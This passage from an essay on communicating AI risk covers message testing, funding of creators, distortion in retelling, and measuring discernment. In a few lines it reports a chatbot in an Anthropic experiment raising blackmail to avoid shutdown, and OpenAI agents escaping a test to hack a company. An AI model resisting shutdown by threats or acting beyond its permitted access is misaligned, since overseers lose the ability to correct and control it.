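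Engagious also changed other parts of the script between rounds. It replaced the claim that AI makes people "dumber" with the claim that AI is "dehumanizing", which did much better. The first claim had done badly because users didn't think it applied to them. Engagious also added a line admitting that the dangers sound like science fiction or Hollywood. That line alone might have made sceptics more willing to listen, and it may explain why participants in the second round kept mentioning *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

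A better test would randomly assign people to one of four scripts, with either the company heads or the incident, and with or without the Hollywood line. Researchers could then measure the effect of each change separately.

The incident is good evidence that AI agents can break rules their developers meant them to follow, but much weaker evidence that AI will cause a catastrophe, because the later steps of that argument are still disputed. A communicator who wants people to have accurate beliefs could tell the story and then say which steps it supports. Even a true story misleads listeners if they come away thinking it proves that AI will cause extinction.

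In the first round, Engagious also found that people supported the six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A campaigner who wants only those policies may not need to talk about catastrophe. Conservatives preferred specific measures to "more regulation", and some liberals doubted that government would enforce the rules competently.

Engagious also tested a reassuring script, which promised better health, more food and a stronger economy. Participants didn't believe many of the promises, and rejected the idea of AI as an "infinitely patient tutor" for children. But Engagious says the script contained many weak arguments. To compare alarm with reassurance fairly, Engagious would have needed a script written by someone who believes the reassuring case, perhaps with more modest claims.

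### Who should speak

Many people may distrust company heads as messengers. In Seismic's five-country survey, 42% of people thought that AI developers don't have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33% thought that they do. Some listeners will trust a warning more when it seems to go against the speaker's interests, but others will see it as marketing.

Trippenbach and colleagues cite research since the 1940s which found that people's voting decisions depended heavily on conversations with respected members of their own community. This suggests that a teacher or union official might be a better messenger than a famous scientist. The idea is plausible for AI but still needs to be tested.

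In a simple experiment, researchers could give everyone the same paragraph and randomly attribute it to a company head, an independent scientist, a local teacher or nobody. They should repeat the experiment with a reassuring paragraph. They should also include a false claim to test whether the most persuasive speaker is also the one who best helps people tell true from false, since people may believe a well-liked speaker's false statements as readily as the true ones.

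### What experts agree on

A communicator can say that experts agree instead of choosing one speaker. According to psychologists' "gateway belief model", learning how many experts hold a view makes people more likely to adopt it and then to support policies based on it. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two preregistered experiments in which messages about scientific consensus increased support for beneficial uses of AI. It is less clear that such messages work for warnings about AI, since the argument from expert opinion did worst in Grace and Young's test.

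A consensus message also needs a consensus. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a Delphi study, a method in which experts answer questions over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers in between. The 272 experts each chose the three risks, out of 24, that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030:

| Risk | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% |
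| Centralisation of power | 23.5% |
| Disinformation and influence | 22.1% |
| Loss of a shared sense of reality | 21.6% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.6% |

If the experts had spread their choices evenly, each risk would have got 12.5%. The leading risk got about twice that, but nearly three-quarters of the experts did not choose it. It is therefore wrong to say that experts agree on the biggest danger from AI.

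Estimates of extinction risk are just as easy to misuse. Kestin and Soares report that 1,321 AI researchers answered a 2023 survey question about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5%, meaning at least half of them put the risk at 5% or less, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%. A campaigner can therefore truthfully cite the mean, and a sceptic the median. Van Erven adds that the survey's scenarios were unclear about what the AI could do or when it would exist, so the researchers may have been imagining different things.

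Who counts as an expert also matters. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of 111 "AI experts", who needed only graduate-level coursework in machine learning or one year of professional experience to qualify. That is a reasonable group to study, but a listener who hears "experts" may picture people who have spent decades on the subject.

An honest version might be: "Many AI researchers think there is some chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similar disaster. Their estimates vary widely, and they disagree about which danger from AI is most urgent." This is less exciting than a headline about consensus and may persuade fewer people, but it also contradicts sceptics who say that experts aren't worried.

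### Whether it is honest to open with jobs

Suppose a campaign collects signatures from people who fear for their jobs, then presents them to ministers as support for delaying superintelligence. Some signatories might never have heard of superintelligence, and others might think the idea ridiculous. Critics would say the campaign had used these people, and they could quote what the founder wrote about people who oppose data centres: "You don't need epistemically aligned allies to create strategically useful ones."

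Defenders reasonably reply that the present harms are real, and that a campaigner can care about both them and extinction. Teachers, too, begin with what students know. The founder expects a parent who worries about chatbots to learn why companies can't make them completely safe, and then to see what that could mean for more powerful systems. Trippenbach and colleagues also want campaigners to connect the two subjects openly, by citing each present harm as evidence that AI needs better rules in general.

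The strongest argument for beginning with harms that have already happened is that the same rules can help with other AI risks. Public anger about young people who died by suicide after talking to chatbots could lead to safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. These rules could also help people catch a system that deceives its developers.

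This argument works well for children but badly for jobs. A safety test won't protect an accountant from software that does accounting well, and passing the test may help the software sell. A person worried about work is more likely to want retraining, income support or limits on replacing staff, none of which would stop an AI system from escaping human control. So jobs, the theme that came first in Seismic's ranking, has one of the weakest connections to the policies Seismic ultimately wants. A campaigner who opens with jobs should either ask for measures that protect jobs or tell people that the subject is changing.

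CFAR has promised to use no method that works less well once people understand it. A campaign could test itself against that standard by telling a random half of its potential supporters everything it plans to use their signatures for. If far fewer of them sign than in the other half, the original message depended on what it left out. A company that talks about curing cancer to win support for weaker regulation should face the same test.

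Engagious's script does better here than a petition that mentions only jobs, because people hear about present harms, catastrophe and the proposed laws in one sitting. But Engagious says it plans to win credibility on present concerns and then use it to introduce catastrophic ones. A speaker who is right about jobs may still be wrong about extinction, so the claim about extinction needs its own evidence.

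A campaign could begin with children and still be open about its aims by saying: "We want independent experts to test powerful AI systems before companies release them. This could protect children from dangerous chatbots now. Many of us also fear that people could one day lose control of much more capable systems, though experts disagree about how likely that is. Testing won't save jobs, so protecting them will take other measures."

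## Spreading a message: reach, distortion and side effects

A campaign can be open about its aims and still reach almost nobody. Most people who hear its message will hear it from a creator they already follow, or from a friend who remembers part of a video.

### Borrowed audiences

The campaign group ControlAI got far more views by paying established creators than by running its own YouTube channel. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, all the videos on ControlAI's channel in 2025 and 2026 received just over 8,000 views in total. One paid collaboration with another creator got 1.6 million, and a sponsored episode of Hank Green's programme SciShow got 1.8 million.

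These figures leave out what ControlAI paid, so they don't show which videos were better value. SciShow's regular viewers might also have watched the episode whatever its topic. Some messages spread widely without any budget, as Shumer's essay did, but nobody can plan for that.

### What a dollar buys

To compare costs, Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, estimated how much attention AI safety channels on YouTube get for each dollar spent. Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer minute:

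views × length of video × share of it watched × *Qa* × *Qf* × *Qm*

*Qa* is the value of the audience, set at 1 for a random person in the world and higher for more influential people. *Qf* measures how well the video conveys its message and how important that message is, compared with an average video by Robert Miles, an early AI safety YouTuber. *Qm* runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the message matches what the person doing the calculation wants viewers to hear. They divide the result by the net cost, which includes the makers' unpaid time and subtracts any income from advertising and sponsors.

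They found that good channels produced 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. The table compares this with their estimates for advertising and with a press estimate that the founder of the Existential Risk Observatory gave in the comments.

| Use of the money | Minutes per dollar | Weighted for quality? |
|---|---|---|
| Good AI safety channels on YouTube | 150–300 | Yes |
| Newspaper and magazine articles | 254 | No |
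| Paying people the average global wage to watch | 10 | No |
| Paying YouTube to promote an existing video | 8 | No |
| A Super Bowl advertisement | 8 | No |

The table is biased towards the YouTube channels, because only their figure has been multiplied by quality weights. Giving the Super Bowl's mostly American audience a weight of 3 raises its figure to 24. On the other hand, the advertising rows leave out the cost of making the advertisement. The press estimate relies mainly on circulation figures, which its author admits may be too high, since people who buy a newspaper don't necessarily read every article.

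### How the weights decide the result

Michaël Trazzi, who posts clips about AI on TikTok, disputed his score. By his count, people had watched his clips for 4.15 million minutes. Abramovitch put the cost at $26,000, so each dollar bought about 160 minutes of viewing.

Abramovitch and Chen gave the clips a total quality weight of 0.1, which reduces 160 minutes to 16. They thought TikTok's audience was less valuable and that clips of other people's podcasts conveyed a message badly. Trazzi replied that 88% of his viewers were over 25 and that more than half lived in rich countries. His own weights were 3 for audience, 0.45 for fidelity and 0.75 for message, which multiply to about 1 and leave the figure at 160. Depending on the weights, the clips are worth either about as much as a good YouTube channel or about a tenth as much.

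Trazzi was rating his own work, and he originally gave himself 0.9 for fidelity, which would have doubled his score. But Abramovitch and Chen also based their weights mostly on personal judgement, and they invited readers to substitute their own.

How the channels compare also depends heavily on the unit used. When one commenter ranked them by views per dollar, Trazzi's TikTok came first with 217, and the next channel had 36. Another commenter would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than 4 million watch an hour-long one, arguing that the first minutes teach the most. Drew Spartz, who runs the YouTube channel Species, replied that advertisers pay 10 to 100 times less per view for short videos because the people who make them have little influence over viewers. Advertising prices are good evidence of how well videos sell things, but weaker evidence of whether viewers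 understand an explanation.

Miles's audience got a high weight after Abramovitch asked about 50 people which AI safety YouTubers they watched. Everyone named Miles first, and three said they worked in the field because of him. Nearly all of them were at two regular San Francisco gatherings, which are a sensible place to look for future researchers, but their answers are weak evidence about the general public. And because *Qm* rewards agreement, an accurate video arguing that AI is less dangerous than people think could get a negative score. Someone who wants to make beliefs more accurate would have to replace *Qm* with a measure of what viewers learned.

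### Training creators

Some organisations train creators as well as paying for individual videos. The Frame Fellowship chose 11 creators from more than 150 applicants and brought them to San Francisco from January to March 2026. Its advertisement, *The Frame Fellowship*, offered flights, housing, meals, a stipend and production resources. The Inquirer reports that, in return, fellows had to devote 60% of their content during the eight weeks to AI's effects on society, which could include automation at work as well as catastrophe.

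In *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety*, one of Frame's founders calls the first round of its fellowship a success. Fellows made more than 260 pieces of content, which got an estimated 7 million views, or about 27,000 each. About 60% of the fellows then received funding or work from groups such as ControlAI and the Seismic Foundation. These figures don't measure what viewers understood. The founder's first lesson from the programme was to aim for inputs, such as more videos and faster feedback, and trust that outcomes would follow.

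Much of the case for such programmes comes from people who run them. Austin Chen, who co-wrote the estimate of YouTube's cost-effectiveness, also co-founded Frame. Mox, the San Francisco venue that helped launch the fellowship, promised about 120 viewer minutes per dollar in an early pitch. In an application on the funding site Manifund, Frame's programme lead projected that a separate creator project would cost $3.90 to $5 per thousand views, compared with $10 to $30 for advertising. These projections may be right, but outsiders should check them against actual spending.

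*Meet the Fellows* introduces a second group of 14 fellows, due to spend ten weeks in San Francisco from 7 September 2026. Several were to work directly with AI safety organisations. Researchers could then correct errors in a script before millions of people see it, but the creator would also find it harder to criticise the organisation's views.

Funders also influence which subjects creators cover. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects since 2025 and plans to spend $100,000 a month. In September 2026, its *Digital Media Accelerator* gave priority to content about the race to replace people, growing harms from advanced AI, and loss of control. Creators can still reach their own conclusions, but a viewer who sees several of them raise the same danger may think they arrived at it independently, when they share a funder.

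### Telling viewers who paid

The Future of Life Institute requires creators to disclose its support. US consumer law requires similar disclosure for commercial endorsements. Bloomberg Government's *Negative Influencing Pushes FTC Rules on Ads and Testimonials* explains that a creator who hides a payment is deceiving the public, whether the post praises a product or attacks it.

Political posts have fewer rules. Fortune (2026) reported in August that no federal rule required creators to disclose payments for them, although California passed its own law in 2023 and Senator Adam Schiff had just introduced a federal bill. A sponsored video about AI risk may not sell a product or mention a candidate, so it could fall outside both the advertising rules and the political ones.

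Disclosing a sponsor does little to win trust. In a survey described in BBB National Programs' *Lessons from NAD on Influencer Marketing and Consumer Trust*, only 14.8% of people said that labels such as "#ad" made an endorsement more trustworthy, and most weren't sure what difference the labels made. But hiding a sponsor was the biggest reason for distrusting influencers, so a campaign that hides its funding has much more to lose than to gain.

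A label on one video also doesn't disclose a creator's other support. Someone who has spent two months in housing paid for by an AI safety programme could truthfully say that nobody sponsored today's video. Viewers need to know who has supported the creator, what the supporter asked for and whether the supporter could change the script. Creators funded by AI companies should disclose the same information.

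Creators can also tell viewers where they disagree with a sponsor. After his paid work with ControlAI, Green told the Inquirer that he leans towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us", though he takes all sides seriously. Viewers could judge the warning better if they heard this during a sponsored episode.

### What happens when people retell a message

A message can change before its audience retells it. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, Spartz made a video about Anthropic's blackmail experiment, in which a chatbot raised the idea of threatening people to avoid being switched off. The video flopped. He then found another detail in Anthropic's paper and replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", and the video got 10 million views. Many people who saw only the title could have thought that an AI had killed someone.

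Researchers study retelling with a version of the children's game of whispers. In *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (2015), Moussaid, Brighton and Gaissmaier gave people information about the benefits and harms of a controversial antibacterial chemical and had them pass it along chains of ten people. According to their summary, reprinted in Bownds (2015), the messages became shorter and less accurate, and differed more and more between chains. People passed on their impression of the chemical's danger more accurately than the facts, because they changed the message to fit what they already thought and so influenced the next person.

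When the researchers simulated this mechanism on a computer, small initial biases tended to grow more extreme, even when the first message contradicted them. A careful account of AI could therefore push both worried and relaxed groups further in the direction they already leaned.

The part of a message that people drop first seems to depend on who is retelling it. *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception* describes the general finding that people pass on what fits their own view of a risk and neglect what opposes it. A worried person retelling a warning about AI is likely to leave out "experts disagree", while a sceptic may leave out the evidence and keep the joke about *The Terminator*. These experiments didn't use messages about AI, so both examples are predictions.

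Even a caveat that most people repeat will probably be lost after several retellings. If 80% of people who hear a caveat repeat it, it has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of surviving five retellings and an 11% chance of surviving ten. A writer can make the caveat harder to drop by putting it in the same sentence as the claim.

Reassurance sometimes spreads further than alarm. *Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger* reports an experiment in which connected people could signal danger or safety to their neighbours before a possible "disaster". Chains of safety signals started more often than chains of warnings. When a disaster was coming, false reassurance spread further than true warnings in the first round, though warnings spread further in later rounds. People could only pass these signals on, so the experiment doesn't show how a story changes as people retell it. The results are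 still a reason to test reassuring messages as carefully as frightening ones.

Wolfgang Gaissmaier, who co-authored the chain experiment, recommends communicating evidence openly, without scaremongering or "an illusion of certainty", according to innovations-report's *Risk Perception*. A communicator who does this still can't control what the fifth person in a chain says, so they also need to find out what the message has become by then.

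### A retelling test for ten people

A communicator can run a small version of the chain experiment in an afternoon:

1. List up to six points that the message must get across, including the main caveat and what people can do.
2. Find ten people who don't work on AI and ask each of them, from 0 to 10, how dangerous they think it is. Put the five most worried in one chain and the five least worried in another.
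3. Let the first person in each chain read the message for a minute. Take it away, talk about something else for ten minutes, then ask them to write it down for a friend.
4. Give the next person only that version, and continue to the end of the chain.
5. Tick off the points that survive in each version and write down any claim that wasn't in the original.
6. Show the last person in each chain the original, and ask what surprises them.

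If a point disappears early in both chains, the wording is probably the cause. If it disappears only in the chain of worried people, they may have dropped it because it didn't fit their view, although one forgetful person could produce the same result. The communicator should therefore rewrite the message and test it again on ten new people.

Suppose the original message reads, "In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked into another company. So AI agents can break the rules their developers set. Experts disagree about whether this could ever lead to a catastrophe. Independent testing might catch such problems earlier." By the fifth person in the worried chain, it might have become "OpenAI's AI escaped and attacked a company, and the experts don't know how to stop it." This version leaves out independent testing and replaces the experts' disagreement about catastrophe with a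 claim that they don't know how to stop the AI.

People might pass on a shorter version more accurately: "AI agents have already broken their rules and hacked a company, but experts disagree about whether that could ever end in catastrophe." The communicator would have to run the test again to find out. A message that AI is safe should go through the same test, since "today's systems are too unreliable to take control" could easily become "AI can't take control".

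### Fear without anything to do

Research mostly doesn't support the common belief that frightening messages paralyse their audience. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum et al., 2015) combined 127 articles covering about 27,000 people. On average, messages designed to frighten changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations, a fairly small effect. They worked better when they also told people what they could do about the danger, and when people needed to act only once. The researchers found no circumstances in which such messages backfired.

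A campaigner shouldn't rely too much on this result. Much of the research on fear concerns health, where people can protect themselves by getting vaccinated, for example, whereas signing a petition about AI makes no one safer unless many others sign and a government responds. The analysis also counted a message as effective if people moved in the direction it recommended, so a false alarm could have scored as well as a true warning.

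In a June 2026 interview with the podcast host Qureshi, the journalist Jasmine Sun said she thinks frightened and angry people protest against data centres and boo graduation speakers because they feel they have no other way to act. When factories brought in machines in the 20th century, workers had unions that could bargain over safety and wages, but most office workers today have nothing similar. A few people have turned to violence. Someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house, and someone fired shots at the home of a politician who had backed a data centre.

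OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, was among those who blamed the language of "doomers" for the petrol bomb. The Inquirer reported that a blog in the suspect's name had mentioned Yudkowsky and Soares's book. That is weak evidence that the book caused the attack, since someone already planning violence may look for reasons. Campaigners should still say plainly that they oppose violence and offer people something lawful to do.

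An early sign of trouble is that people can describe the danger well but answer "nothing" when asked what anyone could do about it. The remedy is to name an action and state its limits, for example, "Writing to your representative takes ten minutes. It won't change the law by itself, but politicians count letters."

### Fatalism and distress

Fatalism is the belief that nothing anyone does will make a difference, and a person can think disaster is likely without being fatalistic. There is little direct evidence on how often messages about AI cause fatalism. Menon and Zhang's experiment on forecast dates gives a hint, since earlier dates raised anxiety slightly but barely changed support for taking action.

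Retelling a forecast can create fatalism if it drops a condition. The median estimate of 70% after Kestin and Soares's Harvard event was conditional on AI companies going largely unimpeded. Someone who repeats this as "people at Harvard think there's a 70% chance we'll all die" leaves out that condition, which governments could change.

AI insiders can also discourage people without meaning to. Sun asked researchers at leading AI companies what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old, and nearly all had no idea. Most expected many people to lose their jobs within a few years. A teenager who heard only that would have good reason to feel hopeless. But the researchers were describing their own uncertainty, and people who build AI aren't necessarily good at forecasting the job market.

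A communicator can catch fatalism early by asking people, before and after they read a message, "Could anything people do in the next five years change how this turns out?" If more of them say no afterwards, the message needs revising. Distress needs a separate question about sleep, concentration or plans for the future, because someone can believe that action would help and still lose sleep. Teachers should be especially careful, because their students can't skip a frightening video shown in class.

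### Party division

In autumn 2026, alarm about AI crossed party lines in the US. Axios reported that after the Anthropic researcher's resignation in September, the Democratic senator Chris Murphy accused companies of racing to build a "death machine". The Republican senator Ted Cruz, a leading advocate of beating China in AI, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said guardrails were needed. The Future of Life Institute got Steve Bannon, Bernie Sanders, labour unions and a conservative think tank to endorse the same declaration on AI policy.

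There were also signs that this agreement might not last. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, political groups funded by Meta, OpenAI and allies of Donald Trump were calling AI safety supporters "doomers" who hold back American progress. David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' dislike of AI. Merve Hickok, who runs the Center for AI & Digital Policy, said that funding for the opposing camps had polarised the field, and that policymakers now either embraced AI safety or, like the Trump administration, resisted it. She thinks this distracts from AI's effects on civil rights.

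Politicians and campaigners often divide by party in their statements before the public does. Engagious found in the summer that conservatives and liberals both supported its six policies. A campaigner could watch for a change in this shared support by showing people the same proposal with a Democrat's name, a Republican's name or no name. If support starts to depend heavily on the name, people are judging the proposal by the party attached to it.

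Campaigners who rely on one party's supporters can speed up the division between parties, even if doing so wins them votes this year. It is safer to find a supporter from each party before launching a message, and to leave out insults that would make half the audience defensive.

### Forecasts with dates

A forecast with a date is easy to remember and easy to use against its author, as Marcus did with *AI 2027* when Kokotajlo moved his estimate later. If a campaign makes ten independent predictions and correctly gives each a 70% chance of coming true, about three should fail, and the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. Even perfectly calibrated forecasts will therefore almost certainly give an opponent a failure to quote.

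Optimists face the same problem. Sun says people often ask her where the cures are that AI company heads keep promising, and that the companies lose credibility after a while. She thinks mainstream journalists are still suspicious of AI because cryptocurrency was supposed to change the world and produced a lot of scams. If she is right, a failed forecast can reduce trust even in people who never made it.

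The retelling test shows early on whether people repeat a forecast's date without its probability. If they do, the forecast will sound like a promise. A campaign can limit the damage by publishing the date and probability together and saying in advance what would change the forecast. It should also be the first to report a missed prediction, as the AI Futures Project did when it graded its own predictions.

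### The charge that warnings are marketing

When Sun writes about what AI can do, her editors almost always ask, "But isn't it just marketing?" The question is reasonable when a company tells investors that its product could transform the world while also telling politicians that it could destroy it. Some critics go further and say that AI safety groups promote rules that would favour Anthropic. The Inquirer notes that two of the AI safety movement's biggest donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, were early investors in Anthropic.

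Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and has criticised its safety practices, denies that campaigners are raising the alarm to help AI companies. But he sees a "real risk" that many in the movement are too close to the companies and too reluctant to propose anything that would hurt them. Critics can check for this by looking at which rules a group supports. A group that supports only rules its funders' companies would welcome deserves more suspicion than one that asks for rules those companies oppose.

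The marketing explanation also fits some speakers better than others. A company may profit from making its product sound powerful, but an employee who resigns to criticise the company usually doesn't. Even a company's self-interested warning can be true, just as a lock maker may be right about burglars, so the listener still has to look at the evidence.

To judge whether a danger is hype, Sun asks people with different interests, including academics, independent experts and members of both parties. When many of them agree about a danger, as she says they do about AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological threats, it probably isn't hype. The risk of extinction passes this test less easily, because experts with nothing to sell still disagree about it. A campaigner who answers the charge that warnings about AI are marketing by pointing to the agreement on cyberattacks should say that this agreement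 doesn't extend to extinction.

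## Measuring whether understanding improved

People can misunderstand a warning even when it contains no hype. But most studies of messages about AI look at things that are easier to measure than understanding, such as how worried people are or which laws they support.

### Why a change of opinion isn't enough

Two messages with opposite conclusions can both change opinions. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta surveyed 2,142 Americans for *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (2025). Some read a short text about how AI could help the environment, others read about how much energy it uses, and a control group read nothing. On a scale from −100 to 100, the positive text raised people's belief that AI would be good for the environment by about 21 points, and the negative text lowered it by about 29. The negative text also raised support for regulating AI companies by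 about 5 points.

Both texts moved opinion. A well-informed reader would know that AI uses a lot of energy and can also help to save it, but these results can't show whether either text brought people closer to knowing both facts.

Self-rated knowledge is an unreliable measure here, as it is in polls. Every version of the texts lowered it by 4 to 5 points out of 100, perhaps because readers learned that the subject was more complicated than they had thought. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite pattern in an experiment with 894 people in the US and India. Those who got political information from a chatbot thought they had learned more than those who read the same information as a list, but they were worse at telling true claims from false ones.

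Support for a policy is no better a measure of understanding, since someone may back a sensible law because they wrongly believe a chatbot has already murdered someone. Seismic's ranking of messages and the Harvard study of estimates before and after a talk have the same limitation, because neither included questions with known answers.

### Counting true and false claims

Suppose researchers show people equal numbers of true and false claims about AI and ask which they accept. People who have read an unrelated text accept 60% of the true claims and 40% of the false ones. The difference, 20 percentage points, measures their discernment. The table compares this group with people who read three different messages.

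| Text | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Discernment | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated text | 60% | 40% | 20 points | 0.51 |
| Message A | 75% | 40% | 35 points | 0.93 |
| Message B | 75% | 55% | 20 points | 0.55 |
| Message C | 45% | 25% | 20 points | 0.55 |

A researcher who tested only true claims would think messages A and B worked equally well. But B's readers also accept more false claims, so they have only become more credulous. Message C makes people more suspicious of all claims, so a researcher who tested only false claims would think it worked.

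The last column comes from signal detection theory, which grew out of studies of radar operators in the Second World War. An operator who reports every blip will catch every plane but also raise many false alarms. The theory separates the ability to tell planes from static from the general readiness to say "plane". For yes-or-no answers,

*d′* = *z*(share of true claims accepted) − *z*(share of false claims accepted),

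where *z* turns a percentage into a position on the normal curve. For message A, that is 0.67 − (−0.25), or about 0.93. By this measure too, A clearly helps, while B and C make almost no difference.

*How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work* (Guay, Berinsky and colleagues, 2023) recommends using discernment as the main outcome, then looking at true and false claims separately to see what changed it. It also points out that subtracting the percentage of false claims believed from the percentage of true claims believed treats accepting a true claim and rejecting a false one as equally valuable. If someone reads 100 claims, 90 of them true, Message C would on average stop them from believing 1.5 false claims and 13.5 true ones. Researchers who want to weight the two errors differently should say so before they collect data.

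### Claims that alarm and claims that reassure

Claims about AI also need to be balanced between alarm and reassurance. This table gives examples of each kind, as things stood in late 2026:

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarming** | AI agents have broken out of a test and hacked into a real company. | A chatbot has murdered someone to avoid being switched off. |
| | Engineers can't fully predict what a new AI model will do. | Most AI researchers think AI will probably wipe out humanity. |
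| **Reassuring** | The chatbot on your phone doesn't rewrite itself overnight. | Engineers can stop any harmful answer by deleting the line of code behind it. |
| | OpenAI's agents fail more than half of research tasks that take a person two to four hours. | AI systems have got no better at programming since 2024. |

A test can miss a large change unless researchers include all four kinds of claim and report each separately. Suppose people accept 60% of true claims and 40% of false ones, whether the claims are alarming or reassuring. A frightening message then makes them 15 points more likely to accept any alarming claim and 15 points less likely to accept any reassuring one. They now accept 75% of alarming truths and 45% of reassuring truths, which still averages 60%. They also accept 55% of alarming falsehoods and 25% of reassuring ones, which still averages 40%. Overall discernment hasn't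 changed, but people have become much readier to believe bad news. A soothing message could have the opposite effect, and the averages would hide that too.

The answer key needs a date, because some of these claims may stop being true within months. Two people who disagree about AI risk should check the key and drop any claim whose answer they can't agree on.

### The dispute over inoculation games

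Psychologists have long argued about this kind of test. In the online game *Bad News*, players try to spread misinformation, which teaches them tricks such as impersonation and emotional language. Its designers call this inoculation because players get a weak dose of misinformation before the real thing. Basol, Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2020), in *Good News about Bad News*, tested 196 people and reported that players became better than a control group at spotting such tricks in 18 fake headlines. But someone who distrusts every headline will also do well on fake ones.

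Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalysed five studies of *Bad News* and a similar game, *Go Viral!*. Players' ability to tell true news from false improved by only 0.08 standard deviations more than control groups', which could easily be chance (*p* = 0.61). Players' tendency to call all news false rose by 0.41 standard deviations more than the control groups' did (*p* = 0.01), so the games seemed to work like message C.

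Later experiments found similar side effects. Graham, Skov and colleagues (2023), in *Mixed News about the Bad News Game*, report that four teams of psychology students repeated Basol and colleagues' experiment with more true tweets. The game again lowered belief in false tweets, but it lowered belief in true ones by as much or nearly as much. Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news reports about misinformation on 6,127 people in the US, Poland and Hong Kong. In the US and Poland, most of these made people doubt true claims as well as false ones. In Hong Kong, none had a statistically significant effect.

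The designers and their colleagues replied with far more data. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) combined 33 experiments with 37,025 people and found that both games and videos improved discernment without making people more suspicious overall. In *Helping people spot misinformation*, Stafford says this moved him back towards thinking inoculation works, but he notes that all the experiments came from the same extended research group. If they share a flaw, such as fake headlines that are unrealistically easy to spot, combining them won't remove it.

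Flaws of this sort can have large effects. In an earlier study of 1,002 people in India, players' discernment rose by 0.45 standard deviations, far more than in most other studies. Everyone rated one set of headlines before the game and another set afterwards, so the second set may have been easier. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, repeated the test with 150 Indian participants but swapped the two sets for about half of them. The gain fell to 0.04 standard deviations, and the data were about ten times as likely if the game had no effect as if it had one. But each set contained only two true headlines, and two of the three researchers had written the original critique.

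The games may work better with practice. *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, by Leder, Schellinger and colleagues, reports that adding exercises with feedback improves discernment. The team included the games' designers. In one of the experiments, which had 2,558 participants, the gain with exercises was only 0.06 standard deviations, according to a summary by Seabrooke and colleagues.

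Nobody has settled whether the games improve discernment, but the critics were right about how to test it, and the designers used the critics' method in their reply. Anyone who teaches people to spot hype about AI should check that they still believe accurate reports of progress. Lessons on spotting scaremongering need a similar check, because they could make people dismiss accurate warnings.

People's ratings of claims also depend on how they use the rating scale. Philip Higham noticed this effect when he moved from Canada, where the average student essay got about 70%, to Britain, where about 62% was typical. He lowered his marks without changing his mind about which essays were good. In *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment* (2023), Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke modelled readers who were equally good at telling true claims from false ones but used a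 seven-point scale differently. The average gap between ratings of true and false claims was 1.0 point for readers who used the whole scale and 2.2 points for readers who mostly chose 1 or 7.

They recommend a different measure, the area under the curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discernment gives 1. In their model, it was nearly the same for the two groups of readers.

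### Building a trial

Suppose a charity has written 300 words on how engineers train and test AI systems and wants to know whether the text helps people understand AI.

The charity should first choose what to measure. It could use sixteen claims, four of each kind, and make discernment its main measure. Some claims should come from the text, and others should require readers to apply its ideas to something new, so that a good memory isn't enough. The charity could also ask people to explain in their own words why testers sometimes miss a fault, and have two markers grade the answers without knowing which text each person read.

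The charity should do a trial run of the claims to check that their ratings have room to change. In the first study of *Bad News*, many true headlines were so famous that people already rated them near the top of the scale. Those ratings had hardly any room to change, unlike ratings of the fake headlines, which the researchers had invented. If the charity tests people both before and after reading, it should also give half of them the two sets of claims in reverse order.

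The comparison group should read a text of the same length and difficulty. If they read nothing, as in Brodeur and colleagues' study, nobody can tell whether the content mattered or people just paid more attention after reading about the subject. Comparing the charity's text with an unrelated one, such as a history of bridges, would show whether the charity's text teaches anything. A test of a metaphor needs a plain version of the same text, as in Hou and colleagues' study.

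A computer should then assign people to the two texts at random, and the charity should include all of them in its main analysis. Excluding people who didn't read carefully can make the groups different again. For example, Hou and colleagues excluded people who failed a comprehension test, which removed 25 of 200 readers from one language-model group and 38 of 200 from the other.

Before recruiting anyone, the charity should publish a dated plan that names the main outcome, the number of participants and the rules for excluding answers. Without this plan, it could run twenty independent tests and report only the best result. Even a useless text would then have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of passing at least one.

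Participants may also guess what the researcher wants and answer accordingly, which is called a demand effect. To reduce this, the charity can leave its name off the survey, describe it as a study of technology news and pay a small bonus for correct answers. The false claims also give some protection, because someone who thinks the researchers want them to be worried will tend to accept the alarming ones and score lower.

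Finally, the charity should test people again after a week and after a month, using claims they haven't seen before. In Hoes and colleagues' US sample, all the effects had disappeared after one week. Jaidka and colleagues cite fact-checks in four countries that still improved people's beliefs two weeks later, so fading isn't inevitable.

### How many people a trial needs

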